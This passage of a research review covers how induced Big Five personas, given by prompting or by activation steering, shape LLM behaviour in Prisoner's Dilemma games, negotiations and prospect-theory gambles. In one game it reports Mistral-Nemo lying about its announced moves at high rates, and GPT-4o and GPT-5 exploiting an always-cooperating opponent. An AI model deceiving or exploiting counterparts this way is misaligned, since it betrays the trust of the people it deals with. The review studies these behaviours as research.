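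Yang and colleagues reduced the gap with a prompt that makes the model answer three questions before it decides: what its traits are, which of them matter in this situation, and how it should act to be consistent. The average gap fell by 21%, from 1.13 to 0.89, and 12 of 13 models improved. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap by 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the full procedure, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly widened it. The models could evidently work out what a trait implied, but they didn't always use it without a reminder. Since the prompt also includes an instruction to be consistent, the improvement may come from the models following that instruction.

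### Superficial traits or a blunt measure

The failure of the Big Five may not show that a model's traits are superficial, because the experiments by Han and Kocielnik would have had trouble detecting a link of the size found in people, which is seldom above .20. Kocielnik and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) had upper limits between .18 and .21 for the best Big Five traits on the three deliberate tasks. These results rule out a strong link but only just rule out one as large as that found in people, and for conformity they don't quite rule it out.

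The comparison with people is also inexact. Human studies compare different people, whereas most of these correlations compare runs of the same model with different random seeds, randomness settings and bland system prompts, so there was little real variation in personality to find. Without a persona, a model's openness score in one conversation was almost unrelated to its score in another under the same settings (.01), so it can't be expected to predict gambling either. Comparing the average scores of different models is closer to the human studies, but with only 11 models the results were mixed. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, as theory predicts, but those that described themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the human pattern.

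Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided both using human trait vocabulary and comparing a model with itself. The 300 questionnaire items covered things that language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The items yielded five consistent dimensions, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same dimensions. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, .40, but even that was uncertain with only 25 models. For guardedness, the dimension on which human raters were most reliable, the correlation was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

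Borrowed human traits therefore don't fully explain why self-reports fail to predict behaviour. The items in Contreras's questionnaire were still general, which could be part of the reason, but self-reports can fail even when the question closely matches the behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly models endorsed statements with their choices in scenarios derived from the same statements. It found an inconsistent relationship within each model, and for several traits stronger endorsement generally went with less of the behaviour.

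A model can nevertheless have stable tendencies that it describes badly. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified their behaviour in 23 categories. For example, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen models more often left them unstated. The models' profiles remained recognisable when Song and colleagues built them from separate sets of tasks. But when asked how they usually behaved, the models named their most common behaviour in only about half of the categories.

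The failed predictions are therefore mainly evidence that questionnaires are a poor way to find out what a model will do. They are weaker evidence about whether a trait can affect its choices, which experiments can test by inducing the trait and measuring the behaviour directly. Han and colleagues tested only two pairs of trait and task in this way, and their weak results don't carry over to every task. Agreeable personas produce large changes in cooperation in economic games, and personas phrased as intentions about risk can change how a model gambles.

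## Cooperation and defection in social dilemma games

Most experiments on induced traits and cooperation use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Sakai and colleagues used the usual payoffs. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points (the reward, R), and if both defect, each earns 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector earns 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator earns 0 (the sucker's payoff, S).

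In a single round, defecting always scores higher than cooperating. It earns 5 points rather than 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the opponent defects. Over repeated rounds, defecting can score lower overall because the opponent can punish it later. Sakai and colleagues used five scripted opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

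The table gives the points that three simple strategies earn over ten rounds, along with the best possible score. Scores against the random player are averages.

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Random | 15 | 30 | 21.75 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 30 | 32 |
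| Grim trigger | 30 | 14 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 105 | 118 | 120.75 | 154 |

To score well, a player has to tell opponents apart. Against the constant defector, unconditional cooperation earns 0 points and constant defection earns 10. Against the random player, cooperation earns an average of 1.5 points per round (the average of 3 and 0), or 15 in total, while constant defection earns 3 per round (the average of 5 and 1), or 30. Against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, cooperation earns 30 points and constant defection only 14. The best score against these two is 32, which a player gets by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when the opponent can no longer respond.

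### Agreeableness in three OpenAI models

Sakai and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play 100 ten-round games against each opponent, with a new session for every game. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to earn as many points as possible in the long run. One condition used no persona, and another used a persona prompt containing the Big Five scores from the model's own questionnaire answers. Each of ten further conditions changed one of those scores to 1 or 5 and left the other four alone.

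| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own scores added | More cooperation with the constant defector and the random player | More cooperation with the same two opponents | Almost 100% cooperation with the other three opponents, a modest rise with the random player and almost none with the constant defector |
| Agreeableness cut to 1 | Less cooperation with every opponent | 0% with every opponent | 0% with every opponent |
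| Agreeableness raised to 5 | Little change | More cooperation with the constant defector and the random player | More cooperation, but a smaller rise with those two opponents than in GPT-4o |

Agreeableness had the largest effect in all three models. It also stood out in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), a simulation in which Gemini 2.0 Flash controlled a group of agents with assigned Big Five scores. Its correlation with cooperation was .55, much higher than is usual in people.

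Models given their own scores may have cooperated more because of how the prompt worded those scores. All three models had scored about 4.25 on agreeableness, and Sakai and colleagues' prompt described any score from 3.5 to 4.5 as "generally cooperative and trusting". Raising agreeableness to 5 only changed "generally" to "highly" and added "strongly" before "prioritizing harmony". Lowering it to 1 replaced the whole description with one of a confrontational character "strongly prioritizing self-interest". This larger change in wording may be why lowering agreeableness had more effect than raising it.

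With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 earned exactly the points in the "Always defect" column. Always defecting was the best possible play against three of the opponents, but it earned 16 fewer points per game than steady cooperation against tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the models never behaved in a clearly exploitative way, even with altered personalities. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that both models defected in every round against an opponent that always cooperated, and won 50 points to 0.

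The older models became easier to exploit when their prompts described them as cooperative, while GPT-5 remained selective. But the cooperative persona probably lowered GPT-5's score too. Without a persona, GPT-5 often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which earns 2 extra points per game against an opponent that has cooperated throughout. A cooperation rate close to 100% means that GPT-5 rarely did this with the persona.

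Sakai and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the lowest of its four settings. More reasoning hardly changed its average questionnaire scores, but this is weak evidence about how it would play. Sakai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that reasoned explicitly were more self-interested, so GPT-5 might have cooperated less with more reasoning. The comparison between model generations therefore applies to GPT-5 only at this setting.

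### Disposition or instruction

A persona described as "highly cooperative and trusting" is close to an instruction to cooperate. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, studied such instructions in the same kind of game, giving GPT-3.5 prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness.

Sakai and colleagues argue that prompt-matching can't fully explain their results. They reason that a model that merely associated agreeableness with cooperation would cooperate with everyone, whereas their models adjusted to the opponent. This is a fair point about GPT-5 at high agreeableness, but at low agreeableness both GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected against everyone, as simple matching would predict. Adjusting to an opponent also doesn't require a trait, since the prompt included the history of the game and an instruction to earn points. A model following both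 the personality and points instructions would cooperate only when doing so would earn more points.

The other four traits are more informative because their descriptions don't mention cooperation. High extraversion, for example, was described as "very energetic and outgoing", yet it made GPT-4o cooperate more with the constant defector. Low extraversion made GPT-3.5-turbo cooperate less with the same opponent. Simple word-matching would not explain these results, but a link between sociability and cooperation would.

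The effects of conscientiousness are harder to interpret. When its score was 1, GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with the constant defector, but GPT-4o cooperated more. When the score was 5, GPT-4o cooperated less with this opponent. Perhaps the description "organized and disciplined" led GPT-4o to concentrate on its game score, but this doesn't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less when conscientiousness was low.

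In GPT-5, almost every change to a trait had a statistically significant effect, but this means little because very small differences can be significant when a model plays hundreds of nearly identical games. For example, GPT-5 had already scored 4.69 on openness, so raising the score to 5 changed the number in the prompt but not the description. The difference was still significant (*p* < .001).

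### Steering instead of prompting

Ong and colleagues removed the trait words from the prompt altogether by steering the activations of Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using one vector for each Big Five trait. The payoffs were years in prison, so lower was better: 1 year each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone cooperator while the defector went free. Mistral-Nemo reasoned step by step before each move. Ong and colleagues measured four aspects of its play:

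- Troublemaking is how often the model defects against an opponent that always cooperates.
- Exploitability is how often it cooperates with an opponent that always defects.
- Forgiveness is how often it cooperates after a random opponent has defected and then returned to cooperation.
- Retaliation is how often it answers a random opponent's defection with one of its own.

Without steering, Mistral-Nemo had median scores of 0 for exploitability, 0 for forgiveness and 1 for retaliation. Steering towards agreeableness raised exploitability to 0.44 and forgiveness to 0.75, and cut retaliation to 0.25. These were the largest changes for any trait. Each round of cooperation with a constant defector adds 2 years to a player's sentence, so an exploitability of 0.44 adds about 9 years to the 30 that the player would serve by always defecting. Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness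 reduced median troublemaking to zero.

In another version of the game, players announced their moves before making them, so Mistral-Nemo could lie about what it would do. Its median lying rate was 0.70 without steering. With high agreeableness, the rate was 0 against an altruistic opponent and 0.10 against a selfish one. With high conscientiousness, it was 0.10 and 0.20. Ong and colleagues interpret the drop as greater honesty, but it may be another result of increased cooperation, because a model that announces cooperation and then cooperates hasn't lied.

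Ong and colleagues also had steered models play each other. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years in prison than two unsteered ones. This is close to the largest possible reduction of 67%, from 6 years per round when both defect to 2 when both cooperate. However, players steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness served the longest sentences relative to their partners.

The models' explanations differed in line with their traits. In the examples Ong and colleagues published, the agreeable model's explanation cited the "kindness and harmony" of earlier rounds, while the conscientious model's reasons were keeping to a consistent strategy and to the move it had announced. If these examples are typical, the vectors encoded more than an association with the word "cooperate".

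Agreeableness has the largest effect under both prompting and steering, and makes a model easier to exploit. Steering Mistral-Nemo toward conscientiousness made it more cooperative, but prompting GPT-4o to be conscientious made it less willing to cooperate with an opponent that always defected. The method may not have caused this difference, because the experiments also differed in model, payoffs and reasoning.

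Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used both prompts and activation vectors on one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They built an altruism vector from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity, volunteering and helping colleagues. Prompts that encouraged altruism in games moved the model's activations along this vector, so the two methods probably work partly through the same internal direction. Adding the vector also made the model cooperate more often in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. This is better evidence of a general tendency than an effect of the word "cooperative" would be, because the vector came from moral advice and still changed moves in a game.

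A vector for forgiveness worked less well, changing the model's language without making its choices more forgiving. Sun and Zhang tested it in a trust game after the model's partner had betrayed it. In this game, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. With stronger steering, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's responses as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It talked about "rebuilding confidence" and offered around $30 as a cautious first step.

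Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expected of others, and found them partly distinct from the vectors for its own behaviour. A player may cooperate because it wants to help or because it expects the other player to cooperate. The phrase "cooperative and trusting" combines these reasons, so Sakai and colleagues' results can't distinguish between them.

### Characters with backstories

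In *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) had Llama 2 play a social dilemma game with short personality descriptions such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals". They called the moves "Strategy A" and "Strategy B" so that the model couldn't match a word in the description to the name of a move. The descriptions evolved over 1,000 generations, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be passed on, sometimes after being reworded using another prompt. Agents whose descriptions included "warmhearted" or "generosity" cooperated in about 92% of rounds. But the rate was equally high for "propensity", probably because that word appeared in a successful description of a selfless team player, so the figures for individual words aren't reliable.

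In *Assessing Behavioral Alignment of Personality-Driven Generative Agents in Social Dilemma Games*, Bose, Ogg and colleagues (2024) gave agents Big Five profiles, had them play two games, and varied whether they could reflect on past rounds. The strength of the assigned traits influenced the outcomes, which partly resembled those of human studies.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used 20 fictional Portuguese characters instead of trait scores. They included a psychology student who forgives easily and a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. Four small open models played these characters in Portuguese over 15 rounds, talking to their opponent before each choice. "Split" and "Steal" replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", with the same payoffs. The opponent was GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt gave it a conversational style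 but no strategy.

Both players chose Split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The trusting and dutiful characters were the most cooperative, while the self-interested ones stole more but still mostly cooperated. This effect is much weaker than the fall to 0% in GPT-4o and GPT-5. A backstory about a selfish man may be a weaker instruction than a sentence telling the model to prioritise self-interest. "Steal" also sounds worse than "Defect", and the conversation may have encouraged friendliness.

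Choices also depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 chose Split in every round of most of their games, whichever character they were playing, while the two Gemma models varied more. Ministral often revealed its choice during the conversation, which gave its opponent an unintended advantage.

The character groups also provide weak evidence about the Big Five. Leon and colleagues wrote the characters first and then used Claude Opus 4.6 to assign them to traits. The high-openness group exploited its opponent more than most, but it had only two characters, one emotionally detached and the other risk-loving. There was only one game for each combination of the 20 characters, four models and two randomness settings, for a total of 160 games.

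### Newer models and their response to defectors

Even without an induced personality, models differ greatly in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using neutral labels for the moves. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.8% of the time and, like GPT-5, tended to defect in the last round.

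Keluskar and colleagues suggest that training already makes leading models cooperative, so a prompt for more agreeableness adds little, while a prompt for less has a large effect. GPT-4o and GPT-5 fit this account, although the low-agreeableness prompt was also a bigger change than the high-agreeableness one. The smaller open models started out less cooperative and showed the opposite pattern. Steering could make Mistral-Nemo much more forgiving, and in Qwen 2.5-7B it worked better towards altruism than away from it.

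Newer models also cooperate selectively without an induced trait. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, which try to take more than an equal share. GPT-5's limited cooperation with defectors in Sakai and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from the model rather than its persona. A more demanding test of an agreeable persona would measure how much it raises the 18% rate, and whether it does so when the prompt never mentions cooperation.

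Playing against hostile opponents can in turn change how a model describes itself. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), models played five rounds of three-player social dilemmas and answered yes-or-no personality questions before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B's agreeableness fell by 0.17 when all three players had the same default prompt, and by 0.32 when one opponent had a benevolent persona and the other a malicious one. DeepSeek-V3.2's fell by 0.09 and 0.15, while gpt-oss-120b's hardly changed.

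Llama's score fell by more, 0.46, when the default prompt was repeated at every turn. That prompt begins by calling the model "a competitive game player", which may help explain the larger fall. When Chang and colleagues added statements that the model had endorsed before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, the score fell by only 0.06. These scores are self-reports, so they don't establish that the model also defected more.

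## Concessions and agreements in negotiation

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two moves, and a persona description can come close to naming one of them. In a negotiation, the model chooses its tone, how far to move its offers, and whether to accept the other side's. An induced trait can affect any one of these choices without affecting the others.

A concession is a move from one's earlier offer towards what the other side wants. A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still prefer a deal to no deal. If the owner of a bicycle won't sell for less than $60 and a buyer won't pay more than $100, any price in between leaves both better off. The $40 gap is the surplus, and the price divides it between them. At $90, the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $30.

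The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. An agreeable buyer who gives way until the price reaches $90 might close nine deals in ten, while a stubborn buyer who never goes above $70 might close five in ten. Each buyer's average result is:

average gain = agreement rate × average gain per deal

The agreeable buyer reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and gains $10 per deal, for an average of $9 per negotiation. The stubborn buyer reaches a deal in only 50% but gains $30 per deal, for an average of $15. The seller does much better with the agreeable buyer. If the stubborn buyer reached a deal in fewer than 30% of negotiations, the agreeable buyer would gain more on average.

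A deal can also be worse than no deal, for example if the buyer pays $110. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore measures the agreement rate separately from the share of the possible surplus that the two sides obtain. More capable models obtained more of the surplus and more reliably avoided deals that were worse for them than no deal.

### Refund disputes

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) measured tone, offers and agreement in the same conversations. A buyer with an induced trait demanded a refund from a seller with no induced trait, who wanted the buyer to remove a negative review. The two could also argue over an apology. The persona prompts were short lists of adjectives. They described an agreeable buyer as "kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic" and a disagreeable one as "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious,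 hostile".

Every buyer began by asking for a full refund, so a buyer who later asked for 70% had conceded 30%. Highly agreeable buyers had conceded over 40% by the final turns. Buyers low in agreeableness or high in neuroticism stayed below 10% for most of the conversation, and buyers in the openness and extraversion conditions ended at around 20 to 25%.

The agreeableness result could be lexical leakage, since an "argumentative" and "hostile" buyer who refuses to concede is doing what the prompt describes. The neuroticism result is harder to explain this way, because the prompt described these buyers as anxious, insecure and vulnerable, which might just as easily have made them concede.

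Conceding seldom produced a deal. Highly agreeable buyers reached agreement in 20% of disputes, compared with 0% for disagreeable ones. Perhaps the sellers held out for more, or the two sides remained stuck on the review or the apology. Han, Kwon and Gratch don't name the model or give the number of conversations. All the agreement rates are multiples of 10%, which would fit ten conversations per condition. If so, the difference between 20% and 0% would be two conversations.

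The same personas behaved differently in a cooperative task, where two agents with opposite initial rankings had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a fire. Agreeable agents reached agreement 90% of the time and disagreeable ones 70%. Neuroticism had opposite effects in the two tasks. Highly neurotic agents never settled a refund dispute, while calm ones settled 10% of the time, but in the rescue task the neurotic agents agreed 90% of the time and the calm ones 30%.

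Tone hardly changed between the tasks. Agreeable agents scored about 10.3 for positive-emotion words in both, and disagreeable agents scored about 4.6. The agreeable buyers settled far fewer disputes than one would expect from their language.

### Job offers and a deal rate of zero

*SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for simulating social interactions and demonstrates it with a job negotiation. A simulated candidate and an AI hiring manager negotiate a salary between $100,000 and $120,000 and a start date between June 1 and August 1. The top salary gives the candidate 6,000 points, and the earliest start date gives another 2,400. The manager gets the points the candidate doesn't, so their scores for any complete deal add up to 8,400.

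| Candidate's trait | Deals reached | Candidate's average points |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 95% | 5,227.5 |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 4,180 |
| Extraversion | 60% | 4,802.5 |
| Introversion | 60% | 4,477.5 |

Agreeable candidates seem to have done better on both measures, but the points are difficult to interpret. Candidates low in agreeableness never reached a deal and should have earned nothing, yet they averaged 4,180 points. The score may reflect the terms under discussion when the conversation ended, but Zhou and colleagues don't explain it. They also don't report the manager's points. If every conversation had ended in a complete deal, an average of 5,227.5 for the candidate would have left 3,172.5 for the manager.

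The deal rates are also hard to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues combined two levels of agreeableness with two of extraversion. With equal numbers of each combination, the agreeableness and extraversion figures should average to the same overall deal rate, but they average to 47.5% and 60%. The groups must therefore have differed in size or come from different sets of conversations.

An agreement rate of zero suggests that the persona prevented any deal. Hard bargainers still accept a good offer sometimes, so a candidate who never does may be following an instruction to be difficult. But the candidate may also have run out of turns, because conversations in this system end after 20 by default. Examining the candidate's successive offers and testing a milder version of the trait would help distinguish these explanations. If a slightly disagreeable candidate reached a deal half the time, and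 on better terms, the persona would look more like a bargaining style.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same system and the same points, found the opposite effect. The study ran 2,000 simulations with GPT-4o across five scenarios, two of them job negotiations. In the negotiation with the points above, agreeableness made the candidate's language warmer but reduced both the number of deals and the candidate's points. It also reduced the candidate's points in the other negotiation, where the start date mattered less to the candidate. These results come from a statistical model that estimates the direction and relative size of effects but doesn't test their significance.

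The persona's wording may partly explain the disagreement. Cohen and colleagues' published description of an introverted candidate includes the phrase "may struggle with collaboration", which is a behavioural anchor because it describes the conduct that the experiment measures. If Zhou and colleagues described their disagreeable candidates in a similar style, a rate of zero would be less surprising. They didn't publish the wording or name the model for this test, so readers can't check.

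Cohen and colleagues also had 290 people take the human role across the five scenarios. The participants' agreeableness had only minor effects on the job negotiations, but 265 of them scored high on the trait, which left little variation to study. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) likewise found that higher agreeableness lowered models' scores in disputes, but that no trait predicted people's scores.

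### More deals on worse terms

Noh and Chang (2024) had already found the trade-off shown in the bicycle example. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, they ran 1,500 simulations with GPT-4 Turbo, 1,000 over a single issue and 500 over several. Agreeable agents closed more deals but got less from each one. High openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism were associated with fair play, and low agreeableness and low openness with more self-interested play. The persona texts described agreeable characters as yielding and deferring in a conflict, which is close to an instruction to concede.

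Negotiating over several issues that the two sides valued differently led to more agreements and made aggression less profitable, probably because each side could give way on the issues that mattered less to it.

A much larger experiment found a similar trade-off without assigning traits. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, carried out about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer or the price of a chair. GPT-4.5 then scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, which covers assertiveness and competitive tactics.

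Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another, this gave them more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, the warmer agents earned fewer points. Dominant agents earned more points in completed deals but created less value for the two sides combined.

These results are correlations across prompts that people chose to write. A skilled negotiator might write a prompt that is warm and also contains better advice, so warmth may not explain all of the benefit. Still, the results show how agreeableness could look like an advantage in one experiment and a weakness in another, since it helps when the main risk is failing to agree and hurts when a deal would have happened anyway.

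### Anchoring

An anchor is an opening figure that pulls later judgements towards it. A seller who wants $100 might open at $150, hoping that $120 will then seem reasonable. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested whether some personalities resist anchoring better than others. They took 161 products from a set of online classified advertisements and simulated two negotiations per product in each condition, giving 322 negotiations per condition. In one condition, they prompted the seller to open above its target price.

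The buyer and seller each had a random level of all five traits, set by adjectives with qualifiers in a method from Huang and Hadfi (2024), in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*. Takenami and colleagues measured the buyer's result on a scale where the target price is worth 1 and the highest acceptable price, the limit, is worth 0:

buyer's utility = (limit − price) / (limit − target)

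In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. Takenami and colleagues set the buyer's reservation price at $2,244, 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. Without the anchoring instruction, two GPT-4o agents settled at $2,150, a utility of 0.13 for the buyer. With the instruction, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450, a utility of −0.29. The researchers used the reservation price only for scoring and never gave it to the agents, so the negative utility doesn't mean that the buyer ignored it.

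Anchoring worked on all four standard models, and it lowered the average utility of GPT-4o buyers from −0.04 to −0.41. Yet in 32 of the 50 cases that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the GPT-4o buyer was more satisfied after paying the higher price, perhaps because it had negotiated the seller down from a high opening offer.

The buyer's personality had no detectable effect on how far the anchor moved the price. Across five traits and six buyer models, all 30 correlations lay between −.09 and .10. Each was based on 322 negotiations, so a correlation much above .20 is unlikely. The type of model mattered more. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 to the anchor, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5.

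Traits could still affect price despite this result. An agreeable buyer might overpay both with and without an anchor, and subtracting one result from the other would hide the overpayment. The buyer's prompt also allowed a higher price if the item was "really good" or came with perks. Takenami and colleagues added this to keep negotiations from breaking down, so traits had little chance to affect whether a deal happened.

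Of the five experiments compared below, only the refund study reports how offers moved from turn to turn:

| Experiment | Tone | Movement of offers | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Kwon and Gratch | Word counts, emotion and personality ratings | Size of the refund demanded at each turn | Agreement rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Deal rate and candidate's points |
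| Cohen and colleagues | Warmth, empathy and sentiment | Not reported | Deals and points |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Gratitude, hedging and positive language | Not reported | Deal rate, points and joint value |
| Takenami and colleagues | Not reported; satisfaction measured afterwards | Not reported, apart from examples | Agreed price |

### Engineered personalities as a research method

In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose using induced traits to study negotiation itself. Textbooks advise negotiators to be warm towards the other person and firm about their own interests, but people find it hard to do both, and they interpret instructions such as "be somewhat warm" differently. Vaccaro and Curhan would set an agent's warmth and dominance separately, for example at 50 out of 100 each, and run negotiations with every combination to find which works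 best.

They claim that agents allow finer control than human volunteers, can combine traits that people rarely combine, stay in character and can negotiate thousands of times. Researchers could also pair every type of negotiator with every other type, or test whether it helps to begin warmly and turn dominant halfway through. Such experiments might reconcile human studies in which warmth led to worse prices with others in which positive emotion helped to close deals, since the bicycle example shows that both can be true.

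The claim that trait settings allow fine control of behaviour is more doubtful. Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models. The two job-offer experiments gave conflicting results on whether agreeableness produces more deals, even though they used the same points. Findings about which personalities work best could therefore apply only to one model and one set of prompts.

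The claim that agents stay in character also needs testing within each negotiation. A new session removes the memory of an earlier hostile opponent, but Chang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B described itself as less agreeable after only five rounds of a social dilemma. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest checking personas with questionnaires, human ratings and analysis of the agents' language. In the refund disputes, the agreeable buyers' language was reliably warm, so checking language alone would have missed how much money they were giving away.

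Vaccaro and Curhan also accept that an agent's warm behaviour may not come from anything like a person's warm disposition. They propose combining many negotiations between agents with smaller samples involving people, and using the human results to correct the simulated ones. This would require fewer volunteers, but only if the human sample covered enough combinations of warmth and dominance to show where the simulated results are wrong.

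## Risk-taking in gambles and investments

A gamble has no opponent, so kindness or hostility towards another player can't explain a change in choices. Economists also have formulas for how people weigh probabilities and losses, which researchers can use to measure the effect of an induced trait.

### Prospect theory

The best known of these formulas come from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992. It assumes that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as the money they have now, and not by their total wealth. The value of an outcome *x* is:

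value of a gain = *x*^*a*

value of a loss = −*L*(−*x*)^*b*

When *a* is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, which makes people cautious about gains. With *a* = 0.5, a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as a certain $25 (the gamble's certainty equivalent), although the gamble pays $50 on average. When *b* is below 1, people are more willing to gamble to avoid a loss. With *b* = 0.5, a 50% chance of losing $100 feels as bad as a certain loss of $25, so a person would rather take that gamble than lose $30 for certain. *L* is loss aversion, the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated medians of 0.88 for both *a* and *b*, and 2.25 for *L*.

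Suppose someone with these values can take an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. The gain has a value of 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5, and the loss, before loss aversion, has a size of 50^0.88 ≈ 31.3.

With *L* = 2.25: 0.5 × 57.5 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 31.3 ≈ −6

With *L* = 1: 0.5 × 57.5 − 0.5 × 31.3 ≈ 13

The first person refuses the bet and the second accepts it, though both understand the odds. The choice changes at an *L* of about 1.84. An induced trait could change a parameter like this, so that a timid character refuses bets that a bold one accepts.

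This example uses the true probabilities. Prospect theory also replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / (*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*)^(1/*g*)

When *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. When *g* is 0.61, the human median for gains, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%.

### Openness and gambling

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues fitted these parameters to language models in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*. They gave each model 56 gambles and asked for the smallest certain sum it would accept instead. If a gamble lost money on average, they asked for the largest certain loss the model would accept. After 15 runs, they searched for the parameters that minimised the squared difference between the model's answers and the formula's predictions. They changed one trait at a time, using the adjective lists and nine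 levels from Serapio-García and colleagues.

Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Gemini 1.5 models had parameters close to 1, so they valued a gamble at roughly its average payoff. An earlier version of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* compares GPT-4o with the students in the 1992 experiment. The students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78, while GPT-4o answered $5 and $95. Newer models may not be risk-neutral without a persona. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models differ in their attitudes to risk, and that most keep their position relative to other models across very different tasks.

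The table shows how the level of openness correlated with each parameter. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Model | *a* (gains) | *b* (losses) | *L* (loss aversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .52* | .44* | −.30* |
| GPT-4o mini | .06 | −.12 | −.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −.17 | −.01 | −.24 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | .41* | .46* | −.15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | .22 | −.34* | .47* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −.33* | −.19 | −.21 |
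| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −.51* | −.32* | −.06 |

A higher *a* means more risk-taking with gains, and a higher *b* means less risk-taking with losses. More open people tend to have higher values of both, but only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet reproduced this pattern. Both Gemini models took less risk with gains as openness increased. GPT-4 Turbo followed the human pattern within the low levels of openness and within the high levels, but not from the low levels to the high ones, where the adjectives change to their opposites.

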